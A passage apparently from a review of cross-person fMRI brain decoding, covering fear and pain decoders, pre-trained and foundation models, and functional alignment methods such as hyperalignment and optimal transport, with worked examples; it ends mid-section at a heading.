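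For people left out of training, the AUC was about 0.85 when the researchers averaged all of a person's responses at the same level of fear, but only about 0.62 for single trials. In 12 new people who did the same task, the AUC was about 0.70. Decoders trained within one person were generally weaker. Some of this success may come from recognising the animals rather than fear itself. Many people fear the same animals, so a decoder that could recognise a snake or a cockroach would predict their ratings fairly well.

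The decoder's predictions were weak, but better than chance, when 17 people did a different task that involved rating their fear of each picture during the scan. These 17 were in the original training group, so the poor result cannot be explained by testing on new people. Part of the apparent drop arises because this test used single trials, which makes 0.62 a fairer comparison than 0.85. The rest probably reflects the change of task and the new way of rating fear. A decoder can therefore lose accuracy on people it was trained on when they do something new, and a leave-one-person-out test within one experiment does not measure this loss.

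Some emotion models do work outside the conditions in which they were developed. *Decoding Spontaneous Emotional States in the Human Brain* (Kragel, Knodt and colleagues, 2016) applied models that distinguish categories of emotion to people at rest. Researchers had developed the models by provoking those emotions. The models' output varied with people's mood and personality and predicted the feelings they reported during the scan. People have to do almost nothing during a resting scan, so this is more worrying for privacy than a classifier that requires them to count backwards on cue.

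### Pain

Population models of pain work on average but can be badly wrong for an individual. According to *Recommendations for the Development of Socioeconomically-Situated and Clinically-Relevant Neuroimaging Models of Pain*, two such models, SIIPS1 and TOPS, predict in the wrong direction for about 2 to 3% of the data they were trained on. For a person in that minority, the score would fall as the pain got worse, and the doctor could not tell from the scan that the score was wrong.

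People also use rating scales differently, so a 6 out of 10 from Ines may correspond to a 4 from someone else. *Influence of Individual Differences in fMRI-Based Pain Prediction Models* found that these differences contributed much more to errors between people than differences in their brain responses did. Better alignment of brains would not correct this. A decoder trained on Ines would learn how she uses the scale along with her brain responses, which gives individual training an advantage that has little to do with anatomy. The advantage matters most for predicting the actual rating, because a correlation calculated within one person doesn't change if all of that person's ratings are two points higher than other people's.

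A signature may also capture only one aspect of pain. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* reports that existing signatures could not predict how strongly volunteers' faces showed pain from heat. Other errors come from signals the scanner did not record. Researchers led by Kong Yazhuo built a model from combined scans of the brain and spinal cord, and it predicted pain better than conventional models based on the brain alone (summarised in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Corticospinal Model Offers New Way to Predict Pain*, 2026).

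Large groups are most useful for comparing people with one another. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Replicable and Generalizable Neuroimaging‐Based Indicator of Pain Sensitivity Across Individuals*, combined six datasets totalling 1,046 people and found that brain responses to painful stimuli were consistently related to pain sensitivity. Knowing that someone is more sensitive than most people does not reveal whether they are in more pain today than yesterday, which a decoder of their mental state would have to track.

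For *Personalized brain decoding of spontaneous pain in individuals with chronic pain*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) scanned two people with chronic pain repeatedly over more than half a year and trained a separate model for each. For the first participant, predicted and reported pain correlated at 0.40 to 0.61, depending on whether the researchers compared sessions, runs or minutes. Accuracy improved markedly once a person had completed more than four or five sessions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Pain Differs for Everyone"... Quantifying Chronic Pain Intensity with Brain Imaging*.

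The models relied on connections between brain areas, and Lee says in AlphaGalileo's *Discovering the “Brain Fingerprints” of Chronic Pain* that each participant had a unique pattern. Paper Talk's podcast summary, *Personalized Brain Decoding of Spontaneous Chronic Pain*, adds that the models failed on other participants. Two people are too few to show how common such differences are. Lee and Woo (2026) also name specificity testing as a next step. Such tests are needed to rule out that the models are tracking something else that rises and falls with pain, such as tiredness or low mood.

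For comparison, *Functional brain reconfiguration during sustained pain* describes a population model, trained on 48 people, that also used the way brain areas group into networks to predict how each person's pain changed over ten periods. Its predictions correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people left out of training, which is slightly too high because the researchers chose one setting using the same data. The other study's correlations were higher, at 0.40 to 0.61. This fits the idea that pain is highly personal, but the two studies also differ in the people, the kind of pain and the hours of scanning. A fair test would apply both kinds of model to the same patients.

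### Why some states transfer and others do not

The usual explanation is that broad states change the activity of large areas, and brains match better at that scale than in fine detail. If an area is several centimetres across, misaligning two brains by a few millimetres makes little difference. In Reichert and colleagues' experiment, seeing the whole figure lowered activity in early visual areas and raised it in later areas that deal with objects and space. The researchers also blurred the scans slightly, which removes fine detail but makes different brains easier to compare.

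Nawa and Ando tested the explanation fairly directly, although this was not their main aim. They repeated their analysis after replacing about 40,000 voxels with the average signal in each of 116 brain regions. Individual classifiers got worse in all three comparisons. Their accuracy at distinguishing counting from sad memories, for example, fell from 82.0% to 75.3%. Population classifiers did not get worse, and their accuracy for the same pair was 70.0% with all the voxels and 70.8% with the averages. The fine patterns therefore held information that helped classifiers trained on the same person but not those trained on other people.

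Happy and sad are broad states, yet Nawa and Ando could not tell happy from sad memories across people, while Chang and colleagues predicted negative feelings across people quite well. Chang and colleagues had 11 times as many participants, and theirs all reacted to pictures, whereas participants in the memory study recalled their own pasts. One person may have recalled an argument and another a funeral, with different images, words and people in mind. A population classifier benefits when an experiment makes people's experiences alike, and loses this benefit when people think freely.

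Chronic pain is harder to explain this way. Its intensity is a single number, a very coarse readout, but the brain patterns that tracked it in two patients seem to have been specific to each patient. A simple label therefore does not guarantee a shared pattern. Transfer depends on whether people's brains change in the same way when the label changes, and researchers can only find that out by testing each state on new people.

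## What does pre-training on many people add when mental states are classified?

To decode a state that no existing classifier covers, a laboratory would normally have to scan a new group of volunteers, or scan Ines for long enough to train a classifier on her alone. Pre-training could reduce the scanning required, because a network that has already learned from hundreds of people doing other things may need only a few volunteers to learn the new state, and Ines does not have to be one of them. Researchers usually present pre-training as a way to cope with small datasets, but it also affects whose cooperation a laboratory needs.

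### The procedure

The laboratory first gathers scans from many source people, usually from public collections, fits each brain to a template and puts all the signals on a common scale. It then trains a network on these scans. If the scans are labeled, the network can learn to name the task each person was doing. If not, it can learn to solve problems made from the scans themselves, such as predicting the next brain volume from the ones before it. Either way, the network's layers learn to turn thousands of voxel values into a shorter description of the brain's activity, and a final output layer turns this description into an answer.

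The old output layer can't classify new states, so the laboratory replaces it with a layer that has one output for each new state and starts from random weights. It then fine-tunes the network on a small labelled dataset, either training all the weights or freezing the earlier layers and training only the new one.

To find out what pre-training added, the laboratory trains an identical network from scratch on the same small dataset and tests both on the same held-out scans. If the networks differ in design, a better score may come from the design rather than the pre-training.

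### Three volunteers in place of hundreds

Thomas, Müller and Samek (2019) followed this procedure with 400 people from the Human Connectome Project in *Deep Transfer Learning For Whole-Brain fMRI Analyses*. They pre-trained a network to recognise 16 labelled states from six of the project's seven tasks, such as moving the tongue or listening to a story. In the remaining task, people looked at pictures of body parts, faces, places or tools, and the network was used to identify the kind of picture from a single brain volume, which takes 0.72 seconds to record. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

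After fine-tuning on three people, the pre-trained network classified mental states in 100 other people with 67.51% accuracy, compared with 32.49% for the same network trained from scratch on three people. With 300 people, the accuracies were 83.83% and 81.91%, respectively. The toy model predicts that this gap shrinks as the number of people used for training grows.

The 35-point gap exaggerates the practical benefit of pre-training. A large network that starts from random weights needs a lot of data, and its accuracy of 32.49% is not far above chance. A laboratory with only three volunteers would choose a simpler classifier, which might have done better.

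The experiment is also a poor test of transfer to new people, because both stages used scans from the same 400 people. If the researchers drew the 100 test people independently of the earlier split, the pre-training data already included scans of about three-quarters of them doing the other six tasks.

In *Evaluating deep transfer learning for whole-brain cognitive decoding* (2021), Thomas, Lindenberger and colleagues repeated the experiment with two network designs, one that processes the brain slice by slice and one that processes it in three dimensions. After fine-tuning on four people, the pre-trained networks scored 69% and 73%, compared with 30% and 25% for networks trained from scratch.

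They also tested whether training only the new output layer was enough. With 400 people for fine-tuning, networks with frozen earlier layers scored 55% and 65%, while networks in which all the weights could change scored 82% and 83%. Even networks trained from scratch did better than the frozen ones, scoring 81% and 82%. The earlier layers, trained on the first six tasks, had evidently lost information that the picture task needed.

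The same study also tested the networks on a dataset from outside the Human Connectome Project. Six people each performed 103 short tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of music was jazz, and the networks had to identify the task. Pre-training raised accuracy from 33.0% to 38.0% for the slice-by-slice design and from 43.7% to 46.1% for the three-dimensional one, with chance at about 1%. These gains are much smaller than those with four volunteers, but each of the six people had given nearly 1,000 training trials, so even the networks trained from scratch had a lot of data. The test scans came from the same six people, in later runs with new music and pictures.

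### Learning without labels

Labelled pre-training is hard to extend to many datasets, because laboratories name mental states inconsistently and it is often unclear whether two experiments involve the same state. Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Brain Dynamics from Broad Neuroimaging Data*, therefore pre-trained networks without labels, on 11,980 recordings from 1,726 people in 34 datasets. This is called self-supervised training, because the correct answers come from the data themselves.

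The researchers summarised each brain volume as the activity of 1,024 brain networks, groups of voxels whose signals rise and fall together. They treated a series of volumes like a sentence, with each volume as a word, so they could use training methods from language models. One method trained the model to predict the next volume, as the model behind a chatbot learns to predict the next word. Another trained it to compress a whole sequence into a short summary and rebuild the sequence from that. A third trained it to fill in volumes hidden at random, and a fourth to fill in the activity of networks hidden at random. These last two methods also trained it to judge whether two stretches of scan came from the same recording.

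They tested the results on 20 states from the Human Connectome Project and on 26 tasks from the Multi-Domain Task Battery, a smaller dataset of 24 people. No one's data was used for both fine-tuning and testing. The table gives accuracy for the smallest and largest fine-tuning groups in each dataset. Chance was 5% for the first dataset and 4% for the second.

| Pre-training method | Connectome Project, 1 person | Connectome Project, 48 people | Task Battery, 1 person | Task Battery, 11 people |
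|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next volume | 64.1% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 90.0% |
| Compress and rebuild | 60.2% | 91.5% | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| Fill in hidden volumes | 39.5% | 89.2% | 63.1% | 86.3% |
| Fill in hidden networks | 36.9% | 89.8% | 71.6% | 87.5% |
| None (small neural network) | 53.5% | 50.2% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| None (linear classifier) | 24.2% | 51.9% | 56.1% | 78.1% |

Predicting the next volume worked best in every case. With one person for fine-tuning, the two gap-filling methods did no better than a small network without pre-training, and they did much worse on the Connectome Project data. The added question about recordings may have contributed, since a model could often answer it by identifying the person, which does not help to classify mental states.

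The best pre-trained model's advantage depends heavily on the comparison. With data from one person in the Connectome Project, it beat the linear classifier by 40 percentage points but the small network by only 11. On a score that gives all 20 states equal weight, the small network was ahead, 59 to 51. With data from three people, the pre-trained model led on both measures.

The larger gaps with 48 people are less reliable than they look. The small network's accuracy fell from 56% with 12 people to 35% with 24, which suggests its training was unstable. Other groups' models, trained on several hundred people, generally score between 80% and 93% on these data, so neither comparison model represents the best a laboratory could do without pre-training. Both comparison models also differ in design from the pre-trained ones.

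The researchers also tried starting from GPT-2 and BERT, two models already trained on text, before pre-training on brain scans, but this brought no meaningful improvement. Decoding brain scans benefited from the training methods of language models, but not from what those models had learned about language.

In *Whole-brain Transferable Representations from Large-Scale fMRI Data*, Peng, Cheung and Su (2025) compared identical networks with and without pre-training. The networks worked directly on voxels, and pre-training used scans from 995 people in the Human Connectome Project. The researchers made two altered copies of each scan, for example by hiding parts of it or skipping time points. They trained the network to produce similar descriptions for copies of the same scan and different descriptions for copies of different scans.

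They then fine-tuned it on the Task Battery and tested it on nine people whose data they had not used in either stage. With one person's data for fine-tuning, it was right 62.3% of the time, compared with 10.9% when trained from scratch. With 11 people, it reached 88.2%, compared with 82.2% from scratch. Part of the gap with one person again comes from a design that works poorly with little data, because a version that used smaller neighbourhoods of voxels reached 25.7% from scratch.

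With data from one person, this pre-trained voxel model did worse than the small network of 2022, which had no pre-training and scored 71.8% on the same tasks. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared the scans differently and tested different groups of people. The small network also had an advantage: its input was the activity of 1,024 brain networks instead of raw voxels. Other researchers had derived those brain networks from millions of brain volumes, so even a classifier without pre-training can depend on scans from many other people.

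### New tasks and new people

Most of these studies test whether a network can learn a new task from a few volunteers. *Across-subject ensemble-learning alleviates the need for large samples for fMRI decoding* (Aggarwal, Al-Shikhley and Thirion, 2024) studies a case where the task is the same for everyone and only the person is new.

They trained a separate linear classifier on each source person and applied them all to the new person's scans. A final classifier then learned from labelled scans of the new person how to combine their outputs. If two source people's classifiers work well on Ines's scans, the final classifier can base its predictions on those two alone. Gu and colleagues also used a weighted mix of other people's models, but theirs were encoding models, which predict brain activity from a stimulus.

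The method beat training on the new person alone in four of five datasets. The largest average gain, about 20 percentage points, came from the dataset with the fewest trials, 50 per person. With two of the three types of final classifier, the gains mostly disappeared once the new person had provided more than about ten examples of each state. On average, the method reduced the number of examples needed per state by 5 to 10.

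The researchers give a rough formula for how many source people to use. Leaving out constants, the squared error of the combination is

1/N + N/n,

where N is the number of people and n is the number of labelled trials from the new person. The first term is the error from having only a few classifiers to combine, none of them made for this person. The second is the error from having to estimate how much to trust each one. The sum is smallest when N is the square root of n.

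This fits two of the datasets quite well. With 61 trials per person, the best number of people is about eight, and in the dataset with that many trials, which had 203 people, the gains levelled off at around ten. With 360 trials per person, the best number is about 19, and in that dataset the gains were still growing after ten people.

The method failed on a dataset of only three people, and the researchers blame the small group. But the dataset with the largest gain had only four people. The three-person dataset also had 332 trials per person, so each person's own data may have been enough without pre-training.

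This method can be used on Ines only if she provides labelled scans, whereas Peng and colleagues' network needed none from the people it was tested on. The table shows what was new in each test.

| Test | Was the task new? | Were the test people absent from pre-training? | Were they absent from fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas and colleagues, 2019, pictures | Yes | Probably not, for most | Yes |
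| Thomas and colleagues, 2021, 103 tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thomas and colleagues, 2022, Task Battery | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues, Connectome Project | No | Yes | Yes |
| Peng and colleagues, Task Battery | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | No | Yes | No |

In the fourth row, Peng and colleagues pre-trained a network on 900 people who did all seven Connectome Project tasks, then fine-tuned it on 12 others to tell the movement task from a reasoning task. The network was right about 91% of the time on ten other people. The pre-training data had already included both tasks, though without labels. Since the researchers split the people at random, some of the ten may have had a sibling in the pre-training group.

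The two Task Battery tests come closest to classifying a stranger's mental state. In the better of them, the laboratory needed data from only one cooperative volunteer to identify, with 77% accuracy, which of 26 tasks a different person was doing. Only nine people took part in that test, and all of them were following instructions.

### When the pre-training data need to resemble the new task

Resemblance seems to matter most when the new dataset is tiny. Peng and colleagues also pre-trained separate networks on each of the seven Connectome Project tasks. When they fine-tuned on data from one person, the network pre-trained on the language task, in which people listen to stories or solve arithmetic problems, did best. With 11 people, all seven networks scored about 83%, hardly more than the 82.2% of a network trained from scratch. The network pre-trained on all the tasks together scored 88.2%.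 Its advantage may come from the variety of tasks or from the quantity of data, since seven tasks provide several times as much data as one.

In *Beyond Single-Source Cognitive Taskonomy*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer between 23 mental states from the same project. For each state, they trained a network to fill in hidden parts of the scans. They then froze the part of the network that produces the description and trained a new part to fill in scans from another state, using only 1% of that state's data. They repeated this for every ordered pair of states, which gave 506 results.

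The movement states helped one another, especially the left and right versions of the same body part, but gave little help with most other states. A state could also be a useful source for another without benefiting from it in return. The group's earlier work found arithmetic to be a more broadly useful source than several of the memory states, which agrees with the success of the language task in Peng and colleagues' experiment. However, these results measure how well a network fills in missing signal, and a network could do that well but still fail to tell two similar states apart.

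Datasets can also differ in their scanners, volunteers and how researchers prepared the scans. *BrainTaskonomy* (Xia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined transfer between 15 prediction tasks and found that training on one task was more likely to help another when both came from the same dataset. Whether the tasks were related made only a modest difference. A laboratory with an unusual scanner may therefore get less from a public model than these studies suggest, even if the model has learned from similar tasks.

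### Do foundation models beat simple methods?

Researchers now call the largest of these networks foundation models, which are pre-trained on broad data and can be adapted to many purposes. In *Brain-DiT*, Xia, Ye and colleagues (2026) pre-trained one on 349,898 scanning sessions from 24 datasets, which include people at rest, doing tasks, watching films and asleep. They trained it to remove noise they had added to the scans.

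In *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps*, Lane, Tripathy and colleagues (2025) compared such models under the same conditions. They assembled an open benchmark, Brainmarks, and used it to test six earlier foundation models and their own family of models, CortexMAE, which they had pre-trained on about 2,100 hours of scans from 980 people in the Human Connectome Project. For the most successful version of CortexMAE, they flattened the surface of the brain into a two-dimensional map, hid 90% of it and trained the network to fill in the hidden part.

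The researchers compared all the models with a simple baseline based on functional connectivity. The baseline divides the cortex into 400 regions, calculates how closely the signals of each pair of regions rise and fall together, and gives the results to an ordinary classifier. The researchers kept each foundation model frozen and trained only a small classifier on top of it.

Most of the foundation models beat the baseline at recognising mental states in people left out of training. The flat-map version of CortexMAE identified which of 21 states a person was in from 16 seconds of scanning with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 82.4% for the baseline. It also identified which of 24 categories of object was in a photograph with 31.0% accuracy. The baseline scored 7.4%, about the same as always choosing the most common category.

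The results were much weaker for people's lasting characteristics. None of the models reliably beat the baseline at recognising autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, Alzheimer's disease or Parkinson's disease, and their ranking changed from one dataset to the next. Some did better at predicting age. These datasets had only a few hundred people and one recording from each, whereas the 21-state test had about 19,000 training clips from 416 people.

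The success with mental states is limited by the baseline used for comparison, which must estimate 79,800 connections from only 16 time points (16 seconds of data). The baseline also ignores which regions are active, the information most classifiers of mental states rely on. A linear classifier of activity patterns would be a harder test. The best evidence on how pre-trained models compare with one is still the 2022 comparison, in which they easily beat a linear classifier that seems to have been weak.

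A laboratory with labelled scans from hundreds of volunteers may not need pre-training. In *Attention module improves both performance and interpretability of 4D fMRI decoding neural network*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained a network from scratch on scans from about 1,000 people in the Human Connectome Project. When tested on new people, it identified which of seven tasks they were doing with 97.4% accuracy. Seven tasks are easier to tell apart than 21 states, but this score leaves little room for pre-training to improve it.

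The photograph result comes from the Natural Scenes Dataset and depends on a single new person, since six people were used for training, one for adjusting settings and one for the final test. The result is well above chance, while Kong and colleagues' decoder was close to chance at picking out the exact photograph for new people from the same dataset. Information about the kind of object may transfer between people more easily than information about a picture's details.

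Some models did badly because of how their developers had prepared the scans. In a raw scan, constant differences in brightness between types of tissue are much larger than the changes caused by brain activity. Rescaling each location's signal removes these differences. When Lane and colleagues skipped this step, accuracy on the 21 states fell from about 98% to 16%. Accuracy at predicting age and sex fell much less, because a model can partly infer these from anatomy. So a foundation model can predict personal characteristics reasonably well while being almost unable to identify what a person is thinking or doing.

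Developers' choice of data may also favour people's characteristics over their mental states. *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* used a 2026 catalogue of 201 data sources that includes collections with resting scans and excludes those with only task scans. Resting scans are easier to pool, but they come with no record of what the person was thinking.

### Right answers from unexpected features

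A pre-trained network may classify states correctly for reasons its users do not expect. In their 2021 study, Thomas and colleagues divided each of their networks' decisions into contributions from individual voxels. They compared these contributions with a standard statistical analysis of which areas were more or less active in each state.

When people moved their tongues, the standard analysis showed raised activity in the lower part of the areas that control and sense movement. The three-dimensional network did not use these areas. Both networks relied more on areas at the front of the brain that were less active during tongue movements than during movements of the fingers or toes. Similarly, the three-dimensional network recognised faces partly from low activity in an area that responds to places, and places partly from low activity in an area that responds to faces.

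The researchers compare this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around him. The comparison is a little harsh, because if Ines must be looking at either a face or a place, low activity in her place area is good evidence that she is looking at a face. Poldrack and colleagues' classifier likewise identified tasks well above chance using only voxels that became less active.

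The strategy becomes risky when the true state is not on the list. Many demanding tasks reduce activity in the frontal areas that the networks used to recognise tongue movements. A network that could choose only between movements might therefore label a scan of someone solving a difficult puzzle as a tongue movement. Tests with a fixed list of states would not reveal the problem, because every test scan shows a state on the list.

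Pre-training could spread this reliance on unexpected features from one classifier to many. Thomas and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the early layers of their networks little and the late layers more. Jiang and colleagues found the same when they adapted their network to new purposes. But the early layers of their network mostly separated brain tissue from background and fluid, and task-specific patterns appeared only in later layers. A new classifier may therefore inherit mainly general information about where the useful signal is. The 2021 analysis also covered only pre-trained networks, so it cannot show whether networks trained from scratch rely less on unexpected features.

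The two networks had similar accuracy but sometimes used different areas to recognise the same state, which is a more serious difficulty for neuroscientists. A map of what one network uses therefore doesn't reliably show how the brain represents that state. Thomas and colleagues recommend retraining a network several times from different random starting points and checking whether the map stays the same. In 2022 they retrained their later models from different starting points and got similar accuracy, but that does not guarantee similar maps.

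## How can one person's brain activity be translated into another's?

Pre-training does not remove the differences between brains, but a laboratory can correct for them directly. Suppose it has a good decoder for Jonas, a source person who has spent dozens of hours in the scanner. If it can convert each of Ines's scans into the scan Jonas would have produced in her place, it can use his decoder on her. Researchers call this kind of conversion "alignment". Alignment methods differ in their mathematics and in what Ines has to do first, especially whether she has to see the same pictures or films as Jonas.

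### What anatomical alignment leaves unmatched

Anatomical alignment stretches each brain to fit a template. It requires the least from Ines, who only needs a structural scan, but it matches fine activity patterns poorly because functional areas often do not follow the brain's folds. Takerkart, Auzias and colleagues (2014), in *Graph-Based Inter-Subject Pattern Analysis of fMRI Data*, therefore avoided matching voxels. They divided a region into patches, recorded each patch's position and average activity, and used these descriptions to compare people.

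In two people from the Natural Scenes Dataset, Beliy, Wasserman and colleagues (2024, *The Wisdom of a Crowd of Brains*) found groups of voxels that responded to food, faces, text and outdoor scenes. Each group lay in roughly the same part of both brains, but after anatomical alignment more than half of its positions differed between the two people.

Functional alignment matches brains by how they respond. *Hyperalignment* (Haxby, Guntupalli and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which a classifier had to recognise a short segment of a film from one person's scan, using only other people's responses to the film. The classifier was right 1.0% of the time after anatomical alignment and 13.7% after functional alignment, with chance below 0.1%.

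### Hyperalignment

Haxby and colleagues' method, hyperalignment, starts from two tables of numbers. X holds Ines's responses, with one row per picture and one column per voxel, and Y holds Jonas's responses to the same pictures in the same order. The method finds the matrix R that minimises

||XR − Y||,

the overall size of the mismatch, on the condition that R is orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or mirror a set of points but cannot stretch it, so two pictures that evoked similar responses in Ines are exactly as similar after the conversion.

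To find R, the laboratory multiplies X', which is X with its rows and columns swapped, by Y. It then splits the product into

X'Y = USV',

where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The best rotation is R = UV'. The reason is that rotating X does not change its size, so the mismatch is smallest when XR and Y overlap most. The overlap is the sum of the diagonal entries of SZ, where Z = V'R'U. Since Z is also orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the sum is largest when Z has ones on its diagonal. That happens when R = UV'.

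With two voxels and two pictures, the calculation can be done by hand. The numbers in the table are changes from the resting signal.

| Picture | Ines, voxel 1 | Ines, voxel 2 | Jonas, voxel 1 | Jonas, voxel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 3 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| House | −4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

Jonas has one voxel for faces and one for houses, while both of Ines's voxels respond to both. The first entry of X'Y pairs her voxel 1 with his voxel 1 and is 3 × 10 + (−4) × 0 = 30. With a semicolon between rows, the full product is

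X'Y = [30, −20; 40, 15] = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6] × [50, 0; 0, 25].

The first matrix on the right is U, the second is S, and V' is the identity matrix, so R = U. The laboratory therefore estimates Jonas's face voxel as 0.6 times Ines's voxel 1 plus 0.8 times her voxel 2, and his house voxel as −0.8 times her voxel 1 plus 0.6 times her voxel 2.

Her response to the face becomes (5, 0) and her response to the house (0, 5). Her house response now matches Jonas's exactly. Her face response has the right pattern but half the strength, because a rotation can't stretch a response. If Ines sees somebody standing in front of a house and her voxels respond with (−1, 7), the converted response is (5, 5), which Jonas's decoder can read as a face and a house together.

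For a group, researchers rotate everyone's responses to match a common template. *Modeling Semantic Encoding in a Common Neural Representational Space* describes how to build one from scans of people watching a nature documentary. One person's responses serve as the first reference. The researchers rotate a second person's responses to match it, average the two, rotate a third person's responses to match the average, and so on. They then rotate everyone's responses to match the resulting template and average again. They calculate the rotations in small overlapping patches that cover the whole cortex, so that the method does not mix signals from distant parts of the brain.

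Everyone must see the same varied set of stimuli. Haxby and colleagues reported that rotations calculated from responses to a film also worked for still pictures of faces, animals and objects. After alignment, classifiers trained on other people did at least as well on these pictures as classifiers trained on the person's own scans. Rotations calculated from an experiment with only a few kinds of stimulus did not carry over well to other experiments.

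The method cannot find a unique rotation when voxels far outnumber pictures. With 500 pictures and 10,000 voxels, many rotations fit the data equally well and differ only in how they treat patterns that none of the pictures evoked. *Fast Whole-Brain, Geometry-Aware Functional Alignment for Cross-Subject Decoding* (Barbarant, Meyniel and Thirion, 2026) tested a version called ProMises, which handles this by keeping only patterns present in the alignment data. A classifier trained on one person had to identify which of 27 object categories another person was looking at. It was right 7.5% of the time with ProMises and 12.1% with anatomical alignment alone, so discarding the other patterns was worse than doing no functional alignment.

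### The shared response model

The shared response model looks for a small number of signals that everyone's brain produces during the same film or story. It writes person i's data as

Xᵢ ≈ CBᵢ,

where C is a common time course and Bᵢ is a basis specific to that person. Each column of C shows how one shared signal rises and falls, and the matching row of Bᵢ is a map of where that signal appears in the person's brain. The laboratory chooses the number of shared signals in advance and keeps it far below the number of voxels. To add Ines, it can leave C fixed and calculate her maps with the same decomposition that hyperalignment uses for rotations. She must have watched or heard at least part of what the others did, because otherwise none of C applies to her scans.

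Keeping only a few signals removes noise and makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, according to Haxby and colleagues. It also removes brain responses unique to Ines, such as her fear response to a scene that nobody else finds frightening.

Recordings from implanted electrodes also support the idea of a shared space. Bhattacharjee and colleagues fitted a shared response model to eight people who listened to the same 30-minute podcast. This raised the correlation between an encoding model's predictions and the recordings from 0.188 to 0.257. The shared space also removed noise from the recordings being predicted, so the gain does not measure how well a model would work on a new person.

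### Ridge regression

Ridge regression drops the ban on stretching. It predicts each of Jonas's voxels as any weighted sum of Ines's voxels and discourages large weights with a penalty. The weights W minimise

||XW − Y||² + λ||W||²,

and the solution is W = (X'X + λI)⁻¹X'Y, where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the two-voxel example X'X is 25 times the identity, so W is X'Y divided by 25 + λ. With no penalty, W is [1.2, −0.8; 1.6, 0.6] and reproduces both of Jonas's responses exactly, including the strong response to the face. With λ = 25, every weight is half as large and so is every predicted response. Real data are noisy, and without a penalty the weights would fit the noise too. With too strong a penalty, the converted scans lose much of their signal.

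*Through their eyes* (Ferrante, Boccato and Toschi, 2023) is an early demonstration with images. The researchers trained a decoder on one person's brain responses to 8,859 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, then converted three other people's scans into that person's voxels. All four people had seen the same 982 photographs. The researchers kept 30 of these for comparing reconstructions by eye and fitted the conversion on the other 952, or on a half, a quarter or a tenth of them.

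With all 952 photographs, reconstructions using ridge regression scored close to those from the first person's own scans. Scores were slightly lower with half or a quarter of the photographs and still above chance with a tenth. Anatomical alignment and hyperalignment did barely better than chance. The researchers concluded that alignment could cut scanning time for a new person by about 90%.

The result with all 952 photographs is too favourable because the researchers scored the reconstructions on photographs that were new to the decoder but not to the conversion, which had been fitted to the first person's actual responses to them. When the researchers used only a quarter of the photographs in the fit, the other three-quarters were new to the conversion, so that result is better evidence of transfer. The scoring also casts doubt on their explanation that hyperalignment failed because it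 overfitted. Overfitting lowers scores on new photographs, and when all 952 were in the fit, the test had no new photographs.

A later comparison suggests that a rotation can work about as well as ridge regression. In *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026) compressed each person's scans, then aligned pairs of people using up to 485 shared photographs. To test the alignment, they converted one person's response to each of 515 other photographs and found the most similar of the other person's 515 responses. It belonged to the same photograph 88.2% of the time with a rotation, 88.6% with ridge regression and 77.2% with regression without a penalty. Ferrante and colleagues had applied their rotation to thousands of uncompressed voxels, which probably made it much harder to estimate.

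### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics about moving goods at the lowest total cost. In alignment, the goods are signals from locations on Ines's cortex and the destinations are locations on Jonas's. A table P gives the amount Pᵢⱼ that moves from her location i to his location j. Thual, Benchetrit and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Decoding of Visual Stimuli from fMRI Through Inter-Individual Functional Alignment*, used this approach for film and image decoding. The main part of the cost is

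(1 − α) Σ ||xᵢ − yⱼ||² Pᵢⱼ + α Σ |dᵢₖ − eⱼₗ|² PᵢⱼPₖₗ.

The first sum is small when matched locations respond similarly to the same film, where xᵢ and yⱼ are their signals over time. The second is small when the matching preserves distances, which keeps neighbours together. If location i is matched to j and location k to l, the distance between i and k on Ines's cortex (dᵢₖ) should be close to the distance between j and l on Jonas's (eⱼₗ). The setting α, between 0 and 1, sets how much position counts, and two further terms control how many locations may stay unmatched and how blurred the matching is.

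With transport, the converted signal at each of Jonas's locations is an average of the signals moved there from Ines's locations. Transport can't subtract the signal at one of Ines's locations from the signal at another, whereas the rotation in the two-voxel example did so with its weight of −0.8. This makes transport less flexible than a rotation or ridge regression, but also less likely to overfit a small amount of noisy data.

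Thual and colleagues tested the method on three people who had watched the same films. A decoder trained on one person ranked 500 film frames from best to worst match for another person's scan. Compared with anatomical alignment, functional alignment halved the median rank of the true frame for people left out of the decoder's training. With functional alignment, the decoder also beat one trained on the left-out person's own scans when less than 100 minutes of those scans were available. An earlier version of the work, *Aligning brain functions boosts the decoding of visual semantics in novel subjects* (2023), reported that aligning with 30 minutes of film gave about the same accuracy as training on 100 minutes of the person's own scans.

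More film improved the alignment only slightly, and a decoder trained on all of a person's own scans was sometimes still better. The main tests averaged the brain's response over ten viewings of each film. On single viewings, which are closer to how anyone would use a decoder on Ines, the rank of the true frame was about twice as bad. Alignment worked best in the visual areas at the back of the brain and remained difficult in the prefrontal cortex, even with all the data.

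Results on other data were mixed. In Barbarant and colleagues' test with 27 object categories, the transport method of Thual and colleagues scored 10.8%, compared with 12.1% for anatomical alignment. In a language task with 13 people, it did significantly better than anatomical alignment. The low score in the object test may partly reflect the equal weight the researchers gave to response and position, since their other data suggested that the method works better when position counts for more.

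Barbarant and colleagues' own method simplifies the position term. It describes each location by three numbers that roughly give its place from front to back, top to bottom and side to side, and penalises matches between locations whose numbers differ. It scored 14.0% in the object test and did about as well as the older method in the language task. Aligning two brains took 34 seconds instead of 17 minutes, which matters when a laboratory wants to align hundreds of people.

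### Learning from different pictures

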